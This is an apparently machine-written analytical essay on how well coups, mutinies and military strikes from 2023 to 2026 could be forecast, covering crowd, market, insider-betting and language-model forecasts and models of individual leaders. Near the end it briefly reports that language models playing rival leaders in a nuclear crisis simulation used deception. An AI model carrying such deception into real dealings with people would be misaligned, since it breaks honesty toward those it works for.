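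Four cases like these cannot measure how accurate forecasters are, since people remember them only because something happened. A pundit who predicted disaster every week would have been right about all four. A fair test would also include angry commanders who never mutinied and ultimatums that expired without an attack. But the cases can show who, if anyone, had the information forecasters lacked, and whether anyone had yet made the decision they were trying to predict.

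### The Wagner mutiny, June 2023

Coup models were of little use in forecasting the Wagner revolt of June 2023, because researchers built them to forecast attempts to unseat a country's leader. Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, said he was moving against the leadership of the Russian army, not President Vladimir Putin, so the revolt probably doesn't count as a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition. A model trained on their data could have given Russia a tiny coup risk for that month and been right. There also seems to be no well-known crowd or market forecast of a Wagner revolt from before it began, and AI forecasters barely existed at the time.

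American intelligence agencies knew much more. *US intelligence knew Wagner revolt was imminent* (The National, 2023), which summarises press reports, says that they picked up the first signs in mid-June and that officials briefed the White House, the Pentagon and Congress a day before the mutiny. Bertrand, Marquardt and colleagues (2023), in *US gathered detailed intelligence on Wagner chief's rebellion plans*, report that the agencies had a very detailed picture, including where and how Wagner planned to advance. The government shared this intelligence with only a few allies, including senior British officials, and not with NATO as a whole. But the people who described it to reporters admitted that they had not known exactly when Prigozhin would act.

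Newspapers had reported the quarrel behind the revolt before it began. On 10 June the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, ordered all volunteer units to sign contracts with his ministry by 1 July, and Prigozhin replied that the order did not apply to Wagner. The order was probably the main reason for the revolt, according to Mind.ua's *Western intelligence knew that Prigozhin was preparing a "rebellion"*. By 21 June, two days before the revolt began, congressional leaders also had an assessment that Wagner's movements pointed to preparations for an armed rebellion.

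Analysts who knew of Prigozhin's plan still did not know when he would act. An analyst who was certain on 10 June that he would revolt before the deadline, but had no idea on which day, would have given each of the next 21 days a chance of about 5%. The agencies probably did better than that towards the end, but the speed and scale of the revolt still surprised Western officials. One person familiar with the intelligence, quoted in Just Security's *Early Edition* (2023), recalled that it all happened very quickly, which made it hard to judge how serious Prigozhin was.

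These reports deserve some caution because anonymous officials gave them to journalists after the mutiny, when the officials had an obvious reason to show that it had not surprised them. Nobody outside the agencies knows how often they had seen similar signs that were not followed by a mutiny.

Prigozhin's decision to stop was a different kind of surprise. His men seized a military headquarters in southern Russia and drove hundreds of kilometres towards Moscow, then turned round on Saturday 24 June under a deal. Three days later, Fortune (2023) still described its terms as uncertain. Someone who had seen Prigozhin's plans might have predicted the march but not the halt, because the halt depended on how other people responded.

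American officials told the New York Times that General Sergei Surovikin had known of the plans and that Prigozhin would not have started without expecting help from others in power (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2023). If that is right, Prigozhin was guessing what other officers would do, like the plotters in Singh's coordination game. On the road, he could see that no large army unit was joining him. President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus later claimed that he had stopped Putin from making a "harsh decision" (Just Security, 28 June). So at least three men could have changed the outcome that day.

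A year after the mutiny, people still disagreed about Prigozhin's motives, according to ABC News' *A year ago, Russian mercenary chief Yevgeny Prigozhin challenged the Kremlin*. He died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny, so he can no longer explain them. If his reasons are unclear even in hindsight, it is hard to see how a forecaster on the morning of 24 June could have confidently predicted the halt.

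### Yoon's martial law decree, December 2024

The standard coup models could not have forecast Yoon's decree either, because Powell and Thyne's data exclude self-coups. Goldsmith counted 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, or about two a year. Across 161 countries, that is a base rate of about 1.2% per country per year, or 0.1% per month. Most forecasters would have given a lower probability for South Korea, a rich democracy with more than three decades of competitive elections.

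But some South Korean politicians predicted martial law. In August 2024 Kim Min-seok, a senior lawmaker in the opposition Democratic Party, argued that Yoon was preparing for it. He pointed to Yoon's choice of a new defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, who had gone to the same high school as the president. The party's leader, Lee Jae-myung, raised the subject in public on 1 September. The president's office dismissed the claims as propaganda. At his confirmation hearing Kim Yong-hyun asked who would go along with martial law today, but three months later he recommended it to Yoon.

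Forecasters had reason to discount the warnings, because opposition politicians often accuse presidents of plotting against democracy and risk little by doing so. Suppose the base rate for September to December was 0.4%, and that warnings this specific are ten times as common before a real self-coup as at other times. The warnings would then raise the forecast to about 4%. An embassy should take that risk seriously, but martial law would still probably not happen. There seems to be no well-known crowd, market or AI forecast from that autumn to compare with this estimate.

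How much a spy could have learned depends on when Yoon decided to impose martial law, and the prosecutors and the court appear to have disagreed about that. A special prosecutor concluded in December 2025 that Yoon had been preparing since before October 2023. On 19 February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison. Judge Jee Kui-youn found that he had mobilised soldiers and police in an illegal attempt to seize the National Assembly, arrest politicians and hold unchecked power for a considerable time, according to Michigan Public's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026). But the court gave as one reason for the sentence that it had not found the insurrection to be planned, according to Peoples Dispatch's *Former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol sentenced to life*.

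That finding probably means the court was not persuaded that there had been a long and careful plot. There must have been some preparation, since troops set out for the National Assembly the same night. An informant in the president's circle could have exposed a plan a year ahead if the prosecutor was right, but if the court was right, the informant might have heard months of angry talk about the opposition and no decision until shortly before the decree. In that case the opposition's warning in August identified the right people before there was a firm plan to discover. This was a trial court's judgment, and Yoon was likely to appeal it.

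Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that President Yoon Suk Yeol wanted to stop the Democratic Party from blocking his policies in the National Assembly. But many presidents face a hostile legislature and very few send soldiers into it, so the deadlock alone would have been a poor predictor. The South Korean constitution lets the president declare martial law, but another conservative president in the same position would probably not have done so. This makes the decree the clearest case of an idiosyncratic decision among the four crises.

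The decree's failure depended on many more people. Enough lawmakers entered the building to vote unanimously against it, and Yoon lifted it on the morning of 4 December. The Assembly impeached him ten days later and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, as the timeline in Caixin Global's *Former South Korean President Yoon Gets Life Term Over Martial Law Attempt* (2026) shows. A forecaster who knew on 2 December that the decree was coming would still have had to guess whether the soldiers would use force against the lawmakers.

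### Madagascar, October 2025

Before the coup in Madagascar, a forecasting site run by RAND, an American research organisation, published a crowd forecast on a closely related question. From 1 April 2025, the site asked whether there would be a successful coup in Africa in the next six months. Sixty-nine people made 463 forecasts, and their final combined forecast was 28%, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2025).

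A forecast of 28% for Africa is much weaker than a forecast of 28% for Madagascar. Africa has 54 countries. If they all had the same risk, and coups in different countries were independent, the risk r in each would satisfy

1 − (1 − r)⁵⁴ = 0.28

which makes r about 0.6%. Even if Madagascar was five times as risky as the average country, its share was only about 3%. The crowd's figure does not show whether anybody was thinking of Madagascar at all. A forecaster who considered it perfectly safe could have entered 28% because of the Sahel. The answer would also have been yes after a coup anywhere else on the continent, such as the one in Guinea-Bissau six weeks later. The question even counted self-coups, and takeovers like the one in Chad in 2021, where the army installed the dead president's son.

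The forecast also looks low by its own standard. RAND's background note lists nine African coups since 2020, which is nine in the 63 months before the question opened. If they had kept coming at that rate, the chance of at least one in six months would have been

1 − e^(−9 × 6/63) ≈ 58%

The crowd may have believed that the wave of coups had ended, because no African coup had succeeded since Gabon's in August 2023. That view was reasonable, and one outcome can't prove it wrong. But the crowd's 28% forecast scored 0.52 on this question, worse than the 0.18 that the crude extrapolation would have scored.

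RAND's account of the outcome misdates President Andry Rajoelina's announcement that a coup was under way. It gives the date as Sunday, 12 September 2025, but 12 September was a Friday. The announcement came on Sunday, 12 October, the day the question closed. Under RAND's rules, a question closes on the day the coup began.

The correct date makes the forecast less impressive. Young people had been protesting over power and water cuts since 25 September, and Rajoelina had dismissed his government on 29 September. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an elite army unit, joined the protesters and urged other troops to refuse orders to shoot. Forecasters could have taken all this into account by the time of the crowd's final figure, although that figure may also have included old forecasts from people who had stopped paying attention.

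At first the soldiers' action was only a mutiny, since they had not said they wanted to rule. The next day they claimed control of the armed forces. Rajoelina fled the country, and on 14 October CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking power. Any local journalist would have known that the unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009.

No published test of the country models covers 2025, so it is unclear how high they would have ranked Madagascar. Its poverty and history of coups would have raised its estimated risk in most of them, but both had also been present in every quiet year since 2009. Most of the useful information therefore arrived in the last two and a half weeks before the coup. A monthly model that used news reports, like the one from Duke, should have reacted to the protests and the fall of the government.

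Officers in CAPSAT may have known more than the public, but perhaps only for a day or two. There is no solid public evidence that they were already planning to take power when they joined the protests. If they weren't, the case resembles the 1999 pay protest in Abidjan that became a coup. One man's role was also less clearly decisive here than in Seoul. Randrianirina led the takeover, but it succeeded because other units did not fight for the president, and a different colonel might have succeeded too.

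### The attack on Iran, February 2026

Forecasters thought a US attack on Iran was likely before it happened. On 1 February, Ma (2026) reported one specialist's estimate of 75% in *Top energy expert says probability the U.S. will attack Iran soon is 75%*. The public crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open also reached 75%, for a strike before 26 December 2026 (*Will the US' national military forces attempt to execute a military strike*, 2026). On 18 February, as more American forces arrived in the region, the price on Polymarket implied a 60% chance of a strike by 31 March and 75% by the end of the year (MNI, *Probability Of US Strike On Iran Spikes Amid Surge Of Military Assets*).

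Polymarket traders did not expect the US strike on Iran to come when it did. On 23 February they put the chance of a strike at 2% for that day and 13% by 27 February, according to IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026). On the day of the attack, 71 minutes before the news broke, the price implied only a 17% chance, according to Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026).

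These numbers are consistent. A steady risk of 2.2% a day gives a 60% chance over the 41 days to the end of March and about 11% over five days, close to the traders' 13%. Forecasters could therefore reasonably expect a war that spring while saying each evening that it would probably not start the next day.

The Jerusalem Post pressed four chatbots for a date in an experiment published on 25 February. Claude at first refused, on the grounds that even the decision-makers did not know yet, but gave 7 or 8 March after more prompting. Gemini first listed diplomatic triggers and then gave a window from the evening of 4 March to the evening of 6 March. ChatGPT gave 1 March and later changed it to 3 March. Grok gave 28 February, if the talks in Geneva failed, and gave the same date in a second run. The newspaper concluded that the answers became more specific as the questioner pushed harder, although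 no new information had arrived.

Within minutes of the attack on 28 February, the claim that Grok had predicted it was spreading, The Jerusalem Post reported in a follow-up. But the chatbots' four final answers together covered seven of the 14 days from 25 February to 10 March. If the attack was equally likely to fall on any of those days, there was an even chance that one of the chatbots would be right, and a one in 14 chance that Grok would be. Grok's answer was a lucky guess or at best a slightly informed one, and one correct date isn't enough to tell which.

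The other chatbots may have missed the date because they trusted public signals. President Trump had said on about 19 February that Iran had 10 to 15 days to make a deal, and a senior American official had told Reuters that the forces would not all be in place until mid-March. Both statements pointed to March, but the attack came before even the 10 days had passed. Fearon's account of Japan in 1904 suggests that a government that wants to strike first has good reason to let its opponent expect a later date. Washington may or may not have planned it that way.

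The final order depended heavily on Trump, who had publicly kept both options open. Talks took place in Geneva two days before the attack. He may still have been undecided on 18 February, but he must have decided by the last hours, so the 17% price at that point reflected the secrecy of his decision more than any remaining indecision.

### Language models during the war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, used the first week of the conflict to test how well language models could follow a crisis. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, such as the first strikes, the halt to Qatari gas production and the naming of a new supreme leader in Iran. At each one they gave five models the news published up to that point, from 158 articles at the start to 1,787 at the end, and cut the oldest articles when the text became too long. The models answered 42 questions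 with probabilities. The five models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

Li and colleagues scored each answer as

1 − |p − y|

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event had happened by the time of writing and 0 if it had not. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.50. The five models averaged 0.72, with the following results by subject:

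| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak and first retaliation | 13 | 0.74 |
| Spread to other countries and new kinds of target | 13 | 0.67 |
| Oil, gas and shipping | 9 | 0.79 |
| Political signals and the new Iranian leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics, which fits the idea that physical consequences are easier to forecast than choices. But the comparison is between nine questions in one group and seven in the other, and some of the economic questions were easy, such as whether attacks on tankers and refineries could lead to significant volatility in oil prices. The lowest score in the economic group, an average of 0.34, was for whether international naval forces would escort merchant ships. Governments make that decision, so the low score is better evidence that choices are harder to forecast than the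 difference between the two subject groups is.

The worst result was 0.18, on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. Most models gave this a high probability, perhaps because it seemed a natural response to such a violent attack, but Iran had not withdrawn when the study ended. The models did much better, at 0.86, on whether the United States and Israel would target the new leadership. That question was easier because the two countries had just killed the previous leader.

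The scoring rule is also flawed, because it rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who honestly answers 70% can expect a score of 0.58, while one who answers 100% can expect 0.70. A Brier score would favour the honest answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive models can look better than they should, and they present the scores as a supplement to their reading of the models' reasoning.

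As of the day before the war, the five models put the chance of an American strike on Iranian territory at 75% to 90%, with an average of 81%, close to the 75% from crowds and markets. The question had no deadline, so, like the crowd and market figure, these were not forecasts of a strike the next day. Some of the models were also inconsistent, giving high probabilities on separate questions to two outcomes that could overlap only a little. GPT-5.4 gave 75% to a strike and 60% to the United States putting sanctions or diplomacy before military action. Gemini 3.1 Flash gave 75% and 65%.

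Later information also seems to have leaked into the study, although Li and colleagues designed it to prevent this. One of the questions for 27 February mentions Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the attack that began the next day. An answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6, supposedly written just after the first strikes, discusses the new supreme leader and Iranian missile attacks on Gulf bases, which came later. Some news sites had probably updated their articles without changing the date. The 81% may therefore be partly due to hindsight.

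The models also estimated how long the fighting would last. On 6 March, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi predicted that the intense phase would end or ease in four to eight weeks, while GPT-5.4 predicted the first meaningful de-escalation in two to four weeks. The ceasefire came on 7 April, four and a half weeks after those forecasts. Before the first strikes, all five models had predicted a fairly quick and clean settlement. They revised their forecasts sensibly once the war was under way, but that is easier than anticipating how it would develop.

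### Bets that look like inside knowledge

Somebody may have known the date of the attack on Iran in advance. Mitts and Ofir describe six new Polymarket accounts that together made about $1.2 million by betting on a strike by 28 February. Some of the bets were bought for as little as 10 cents per contract, and each contract paid a dollar. One account made its first trade 71 minutes before the news and earned about $553,000. CTech reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found most of the accounts had bet only on the timing of the attack. One had first lost money on an earlier date, as one would expect from a person who knew of the plan but not the day, or from a gambler who kept trying.

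The evidence about Venezuela is stronger, because prosecutors have named a suspect. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas before dawn on 3 January 2026. In *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, the Justice Department alleges that Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier, helped to plan and carry out the raid. Prosecutors say he opened a Polymarket account on 26 December, bet about $33,034 on outcomes such as Maduro's removal by 31 January, and made $409,881 in profit. The announcement dates his last bets to 26 January, which must be a mistake because the raid was three weeks earlier. Cohen (2026), in *US soldier pleads not guilty to charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, dates the bets to between 27 December and 2 January.

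Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and the court provisionally scheduled his trial for 7 December 2026 (Charalambous, 2026, *Tentative trial date set for soldier who allegedly made $400,000*). If the figures are right, he paid an average of about 7 cents for each dollar he collected, so other traders considered these outcomes very unlikely while the operation was already being prepared. Better reasoning about Maduro's position might have raised the price a little, but the main thing the public lacked was secret military information.

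Individual cases could still be coincidences that attracted attention because they paid off. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) therefore examined every market that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It counted long-shot bets, meaning purchases of at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. If prices are accurate, no more than 35% of such bets should win. The share that won was 14% across all markets, 23.5% in election markets and 52% in military and defence markets.

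Bets placed before the American strike on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 show the same pattern on a small scale. The strike came on a Saturday evening. Gamblers placed no winning long-shot bets in the markets for Thursday and Friday, but they placed 19 in the markets for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, mostly in the last hours before the strike. Eight accounts made a combined profit of $1.8 million.

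The 52% success rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because the bets were not independent. The strike in June 2025 settled the Saturday, Sunday and Monday markets at once, so 19 winning bets came from one event. A few surprise attacks could produce a high success rate even if every bettor was guessing. Some traders also copy accounts that look well informed, so one insider could account for several winning bets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective acknowledges that mispricing and chance can explain some long-shot wins, but it argues that the timing and the small number of very successful accounts suggest inside information.

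Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets for suspicious account-market pairs, using the size, timing, direction and profitability of the bets. They flagged 210,718 pairs, in which the traders won 69.9% of the time. This rate is high partly because profitability was one of the criteria. They report that it far exceeded what randomly reshuffling the data produced, but concede that they cannot see what any trader knew.

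Bets on peace, as well as war, have raised suspicions of insider trading. Golden reports in *U.S. soldier charged with using classified intel* that new accounts made well-timed bets on the ceasefire of 7 April, and that the White House warned its staff against trading on private information. Israeli authorities have indicted a reservist and a civilian for allegedly betting with classified information. These cases make it very likely that insiders could have forecast almost perfectly some of the events that looked random to the public, though they don't establish how many bettors were insiders.

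### Secret, undecided or badly judged

The table groups the cases by what an outside forecaster lacked. Two cases have more than one row because the start and outcome of a crisis, or whether and when an attack happens, can be unpredictable for different reasons.

| Event | Expectation beforehand | Who knew more | Main source of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner's revolt | No well-known public forecast | US agencies, perhaps some Russian generals | A secret plan behind a public quarrel |
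| Wagner's halt | No well-known public forecast | Probably nobody before that day | Not yet decided |
| Yoon's decree | Opposition warnings without a probability | Yoon, his defence minister and a few commanders | Secret at the end, possibly undecided in the autumn |
| Madagascar's coup | 28% for the whole of Africa | Perhaps officers in CAPSAT | Probably undecided until the protests, and a vague question |
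| Attack on Iran in 2026 | 75% | US and Israeli planners | No real miss |
| Attack on Iran by 28 February | 17% on the day | Planners and probably some bettors | A secret date |

The table has fewer clear examples of bad judgement than of secrecy, partly because so few people had published a forecast that could be wrong. The best candidate for bad judgement is the RAND crowd's forecast, which was well below the recent rate of African coups. Observers who dismissed the warnings in Seoul may have made a similar mistake, but we can't tell how large it was without their probabilities. Better models of public information might have improved both forecasts without making either close to certain.

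The classification also depends on the date of the forecast. On 1 June 2023 Shoigu had not yet issued the order that provoked Prigozhin, so there may have been no plan for a spy to find. By 21 June American agencies had found one. On 24 June the outcome was uncertain again, because Prigozhin had to decide whether to go on. Intelligence could have helped most around 21 June. On the other two dates, a forecaster would have had to predict how Prigozhin would react to something that had not happened yet.

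## Can a model of the individual leader predict the leader's decisions?

A forecaster needs some kind of model of Prigozhin to predict how he would react to an order or an offer. Researchers have tried to model leaders using the leaders' speeches, game theory, volunteers who act out a conflict and, more recently, language models. These models would be of little use if different leaders made much the same decisions in the same situation.

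### Does it matter who leads?

Countries often change leaders for reasons that also affect what happens next, so comparing leaders' records doesn't settle the question. If a recession brings down a government, the next leader may get credit for a recovery that was coming anyway. Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since a heart attack or a plane crash usually has little to do with the state of the economy. They counted 77 such deaths between 1945 and 2000, and could measure the change in economic growth around 57 of them. They left out assassinations, which unrest or hard times might have prompted.

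For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they tested whether it changed more around these deaths than at other times. In their model, the variance of the change is

2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

where σ² is the normal variance of yearly growth, T is the number of years in each average, θ is the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. If leaders made no difference, only the first term would remain. The actual variance was 31% larger than that. With σ at about 6 percentage points and ρ at zero, this makes θ about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a very large effect. Their two tests gave p-values of 0.057 and 0.017, and they found nothing unusual when they repeated the exercise with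 dates five or six years too early.

The effect was larger in autocracies, at 2.1 points, and was not detected in democracies. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, also found that leaders matter more in autocracies. They shuffled the order of each country's leaders to see how much of the apparent pattern chance alone would produce. But Easterly and Pennings (2025), in *Leader value added*, found that leaders of non-democracies were not much more likely than leaders of democracies to stand out as good or bad for growth.

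Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after a leader's death, though conflicts are rare and 57 deaths may be too few to show an effect. *Leader age and international conflict* (2023) provides better evidence from a natural experiment, which found that individual leaders have a significant independent effect on foreign policy.

A forecaster can accept that leaders matter and still not know what a given leader will do. Economic growth rose after some leaders' deaths and fell after others, so the average change was almost zero, and neither the leader's age nor time in office predicted the direction. Berry and Fowler concede that they can't estimate any single leader's effect with confidence. Researchers can show that leaders differ by averaging over dozens of them, but a forecast of one president's decision can't use that averaging.

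### Profiles from speeches

Political psychologists try to infer leaders' beliefs and personalities from what they say in public. One method, operational code analysis, goes back to Nathan Leites's work on Soviet leaders in 1951. It measures beliefs about politics, such as whether other people are mostly hostile and whether threats work better than cooperation. Researchers now use software that picks out verbs and sorts them by who is acting and how friendly the action is. Suppose a leader's speeches mention 200 actions by others, 130 of them cooperative and 70 hostile. The leader's score for how friendly the political world seems is then

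(130 − 70) / 200 = 0.30

on a scale from −1 to 1.

The other main method, leadership trait analysis, scores seven traits, including distrust of others, need for power and conceptual complexity. It also relies largely on counting words. A leader who often says "possibly" and rarely says "absolutely" scores high on conceptual complexity. *Leaders*, by Schafer and Lambert, gives scores on both methods for 130 leaders from 34 countries, each with at least 4,000 words of text.

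Neither method seems to have a public record of forecasts that could be scored. White's *Profiling the President* uses both to explain Donald Trump's nationalistic foreign policy, but only after the decisions had been made. Explaining a decision afterwards is much easier than predicting it, because a profile with seven traits will usually contain one that fits. A proper test would publish probabilities before the decisions and compare them with those of a forecaster who knew the situation but had not seen the profile.

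Even a valid profile of a leader might not change a forecast much. Estimates based on leaders' psychology, politics and life experience suggest that the chance of starting a conflict rises from about 3% for the most dovish leaders to about 6% for the most hawkish. The risk roughly doubles, but a forecaster should still predict that neither kind of leader will start a conflict.

Public speeches are also a doubtful source. Speechwriters draft many of them, and leaders who are planning something have good reason to hide it. When the South Korean defence minister dismissed the idea of martial law at his confirmation hearing, software would have counted his words as evidence against any such plan. A profile also averages thousands of words, so it will hardly change between a quiet day and a coup the next day.

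The leader may not be the one who decides, either. Hermann, Preston and colleagues, in *Who Leads Matters*, distinguish decisions by a single leader, a group and a coalition, and note that the same government can switch between them over time and from issue to issue. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites a foreign-policy experiment in which groups initially judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. An accurate profile of a president could therefore be misleading if a security council makes the decision.

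### Game theory and the claim of 90% accuracy

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita models a decision as a contest among everyone with a stake in it. Experts estimate what outcome each player wants, how much power the player has and how much the player cares about the issue. The computer multiplies power by concern to give each player a weight and finds the weighted median of the players' positions. It then simulates rounds of offers and threats that may shift that position.

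Suppose a government is deciding how much back pay to give mutinous soldiers, from 0 (nothing) to 100 (everything they ask for):

| Player | Position | Power | Concern | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance minister | 10 | 40 | 40% | 16 |
| President | 20 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Army chief | 60 | 80 | 90% | 72 |

The weights add up to 138. Counting up from the lowest position, the finance minister and the president together have a weight of 66, which is less than half the total, so the middle position is the army chief's, at 60. If the expert had put the president's concern at 60% instead of 50%, the president's weight would be 60 and the middle position would fall to 20. This small change in one expert's judgement would turn a generous offer into a meagre one, though the later bargaining could narrow the gap.

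Bueno de Mesquita has claimed that his forecasts are about 90% accurate, citing an evaluation by Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst. Critics object that many of the forecasts were secret or commercial, so outsiders can't check how hard the questions were or what counted as a correct answer. It is also unclear how much of the accuracy came from the experts who supplied the model's numbers. Feder reported that the CIA's conventional analysis was right about as often but was less precise. If so, the model's main advantage was precision, and the 90% accuracy was due more to the questions than to the model.

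The method is least useful when one ruler decides alone. If the ruler has more than half of the total weight, the middle position is the expert's estimate of what the ruler wants, so the calculation adds nothing to that estimate.

For a long time, there was little published evidence that game theory could forecast decisions. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) reports asking for evidence that it predicts real conflicts, writing to 474 addresses he had previously used to recruit game theorists. He received eighteen replies, some of them automatic, and none contained substantive evidence, though one game theorist, Steven Brams, said that events had mostly borne out his predictions about Northern Ireland.

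### Acting out the conflict

Green then ran his own test with six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' strike and a pay dispute in American football. Game theorists and people using unaided judgement read descriptions of the conflicts and predicted the decisions. Other people took the roles of the parties and acted out the conflicts, and Green counted the decisions they reached as forecasts. The game theorists were right in 37% of their forecasts, the people using unaided judgement in 28%, and the role-players in 64%.

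The results varied widely from one conflict to another, as figures in Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, show:

| Conflict | Correct by unaided judgement | Correct by role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 5% | 29% |
| Plan for a distribution deal | 5% | 75% |
| Football players' pay | 27% | 60% |
| Steel company's investment | 29% | 59% |
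| Drug company's policy | 34% | 76% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 68% | 82% |

Green later added conflicts of types that game theorists preferred, in case the first set had put them at a disadvantage. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports results for eight conflicts, including five from the earlier research. Game theorists were right in 31% of 102 forecasts, and students using unaided judgement in 32% of 357. Students who role-played the conflicts, a method by then called simulated interaction, were right in 62% of 105 forecasts. In related experiments, experts on conflict using unaided judgement did no better than game theorists, but experts were right 45% of the time when they systematically compared each conflict with similar past ones.

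The best method, acting out the conflict, needed neither experts nor mathematics. It may help because people have to respond to each other's moves, which are hard to anticipate just by thinking about them. But Green's hundreds of forecasts concern only eight conflicts, and people forecasting the same conflict share the same difficulties, so a few different cases could change the averages considerably.

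Armstrong defended the experiments, arguing that their design had, if anything, favoured game theory. But he had a stake in role-playing, since three of the six original conflicts came from his earlier research on the method. He had also expected the reviewers to reject the paper, so he told Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to their concerns.

The task was also much easier than forecasting a coup. Participants chose from a short list of possible decisions. In the five original conflicts other than the drug company's, guessing would have been right about 28% of the time, which corresponds to three or four options each. Yoon's advisers and opponents had no such list, and most lists would probably not have included martial law. Green's participants also knew that a decision was due, while a forecaster in a crisis often has to predict whether and when there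 will be one. Finally, the descriptions were written after the conflicts were over, which makes it easier to include the facts that turned out to matter.

Most of the original conflicts were business or pay disputes, and none involved a ruler deciding alone whether to use force. Role-playing could be especially weak when such a decision is peculiar to the leader, because other people play the leader's part. If 50 students play a South Korean president with a hostile parliament and none of them sends in soldiers, that is good evidence about most presidents but weak evidence about Yoon. Disagreement among the students, however, would suggest that the leader's character could affect the decision.

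### Virtual presidents

In principle, a language model could play the particular leader rather than just the role. The CIA has built a chatbot that lets its analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, according to *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), The Star's reprint of a New York Times report. The agency has long written profiles of leaders from public information and spies' reports to predict their behaviour, and the chatbot now helps with that work. Nand Mulchandani, the agency's chief technology officer at the time, praised how quickly and cheaply it had put the tool into use. The report includes no figures on how often the virtual leaders had been right.

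The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, has a more ambitious project called Kallisti. *Wanted* (Keller, 2025) describes its aim as an "algorithmic theory of mind" that would simulate how an adversary sees a situation, what risks and rewards they weigh, and what they will do next. DARPA planned 30 months of work and asked for proposals by April 2025, so the programme can't finish before October 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any accuracy scores for it.

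The CIA or DARPA may have tested these systems in secret, but there is little public research to compare them with. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 research records, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that directly evaluate AI for statecraft. Seven of these use games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The other five cover topics such as escalation, military safety and bias about disputed territory, and none appears to test whether a model can predict a named leader's decisions.

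### How well can a model imitate a person?

Researchers have tested the same idea on ordinary people using digital twins, which are language models that each imitate a particular person based on information about them. Tianyi Peng and colleagues built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions each, then compared the twins with the people in 19 preregistered studies, according to The Living Library, a collection of governance research. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.20, and the twins were only slightly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information.

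A correlation of 0.20 is very low. If answers follow a bell curve, the chance that a twin puts its human on the correct side of the average is

1/2 + arcsin(0.20)/π ≈ 56%

against 50% for a coin toss. Even a perfect twin would fall short of a correlation of 1, because people don't always give the same answer twice, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

A twin of a foreign leader would have the advantage of a long public record, often on the subjects a forecaster cares about, whereas the volunteers' twins had to predict answers on new topics. But the volunteers had answered the questions themselves and had little reason to mislead anyone, while a president planning a coup against parliament has good reason to. Two of the distortions that Peng and colleagues found, excessive rationality and reliance on stereotypes, would also be dangerous here. A very rational twin of Yoon might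 well have predicted that he would not try martial law because it would fail.

More detail about a leader doesn't necessarily improve the predictions. *Digital Twins* (2025), a page by DAPLab, the research group behind the twins, reports that richer descriptions of people made the simulated answers more politically progressive and less representative. A detailed profile of a nationalist general could therefore produce a less convincing simulation than a short one, though the group did not test generals.

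### Pacifists and sociopaths in a war game

A war game tests more directly whether models can play different characters in a crisis. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise an American president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. They then gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same briefing and asked each to simulate whole teams of players. Over two moves, the teams could choose from 21 actions, such as holding fire or launching cyber operations.

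The GPT-3.5 simulations seemed fairly realistic, since the model chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, with no statistically significant difference. This was true of only ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so using a more capable model did not make the simulations closer to the experts' choices.

Lamparth and colleagues described the simulated players as pacifists in some runs and as aggressive sociopaths in others, and found no significant change in the results. The models also wrote discussions in which the players hardly disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". If a model makes a pacifist and a sociopath act alike, there is little reason to trust it to capture the smaller differences between two real generals.

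All three models are now old, and nobody seems to have published the same test with the best models of 2026. Newer models can certainly play a more cunning leader. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) describes a nuclear crisis simulation by Kenneth Payne in which recent models, playing rival leaders, used deception and reasoned about each other's beliefs. But the simulation doesn't show that they can predict what a particular leader would do.

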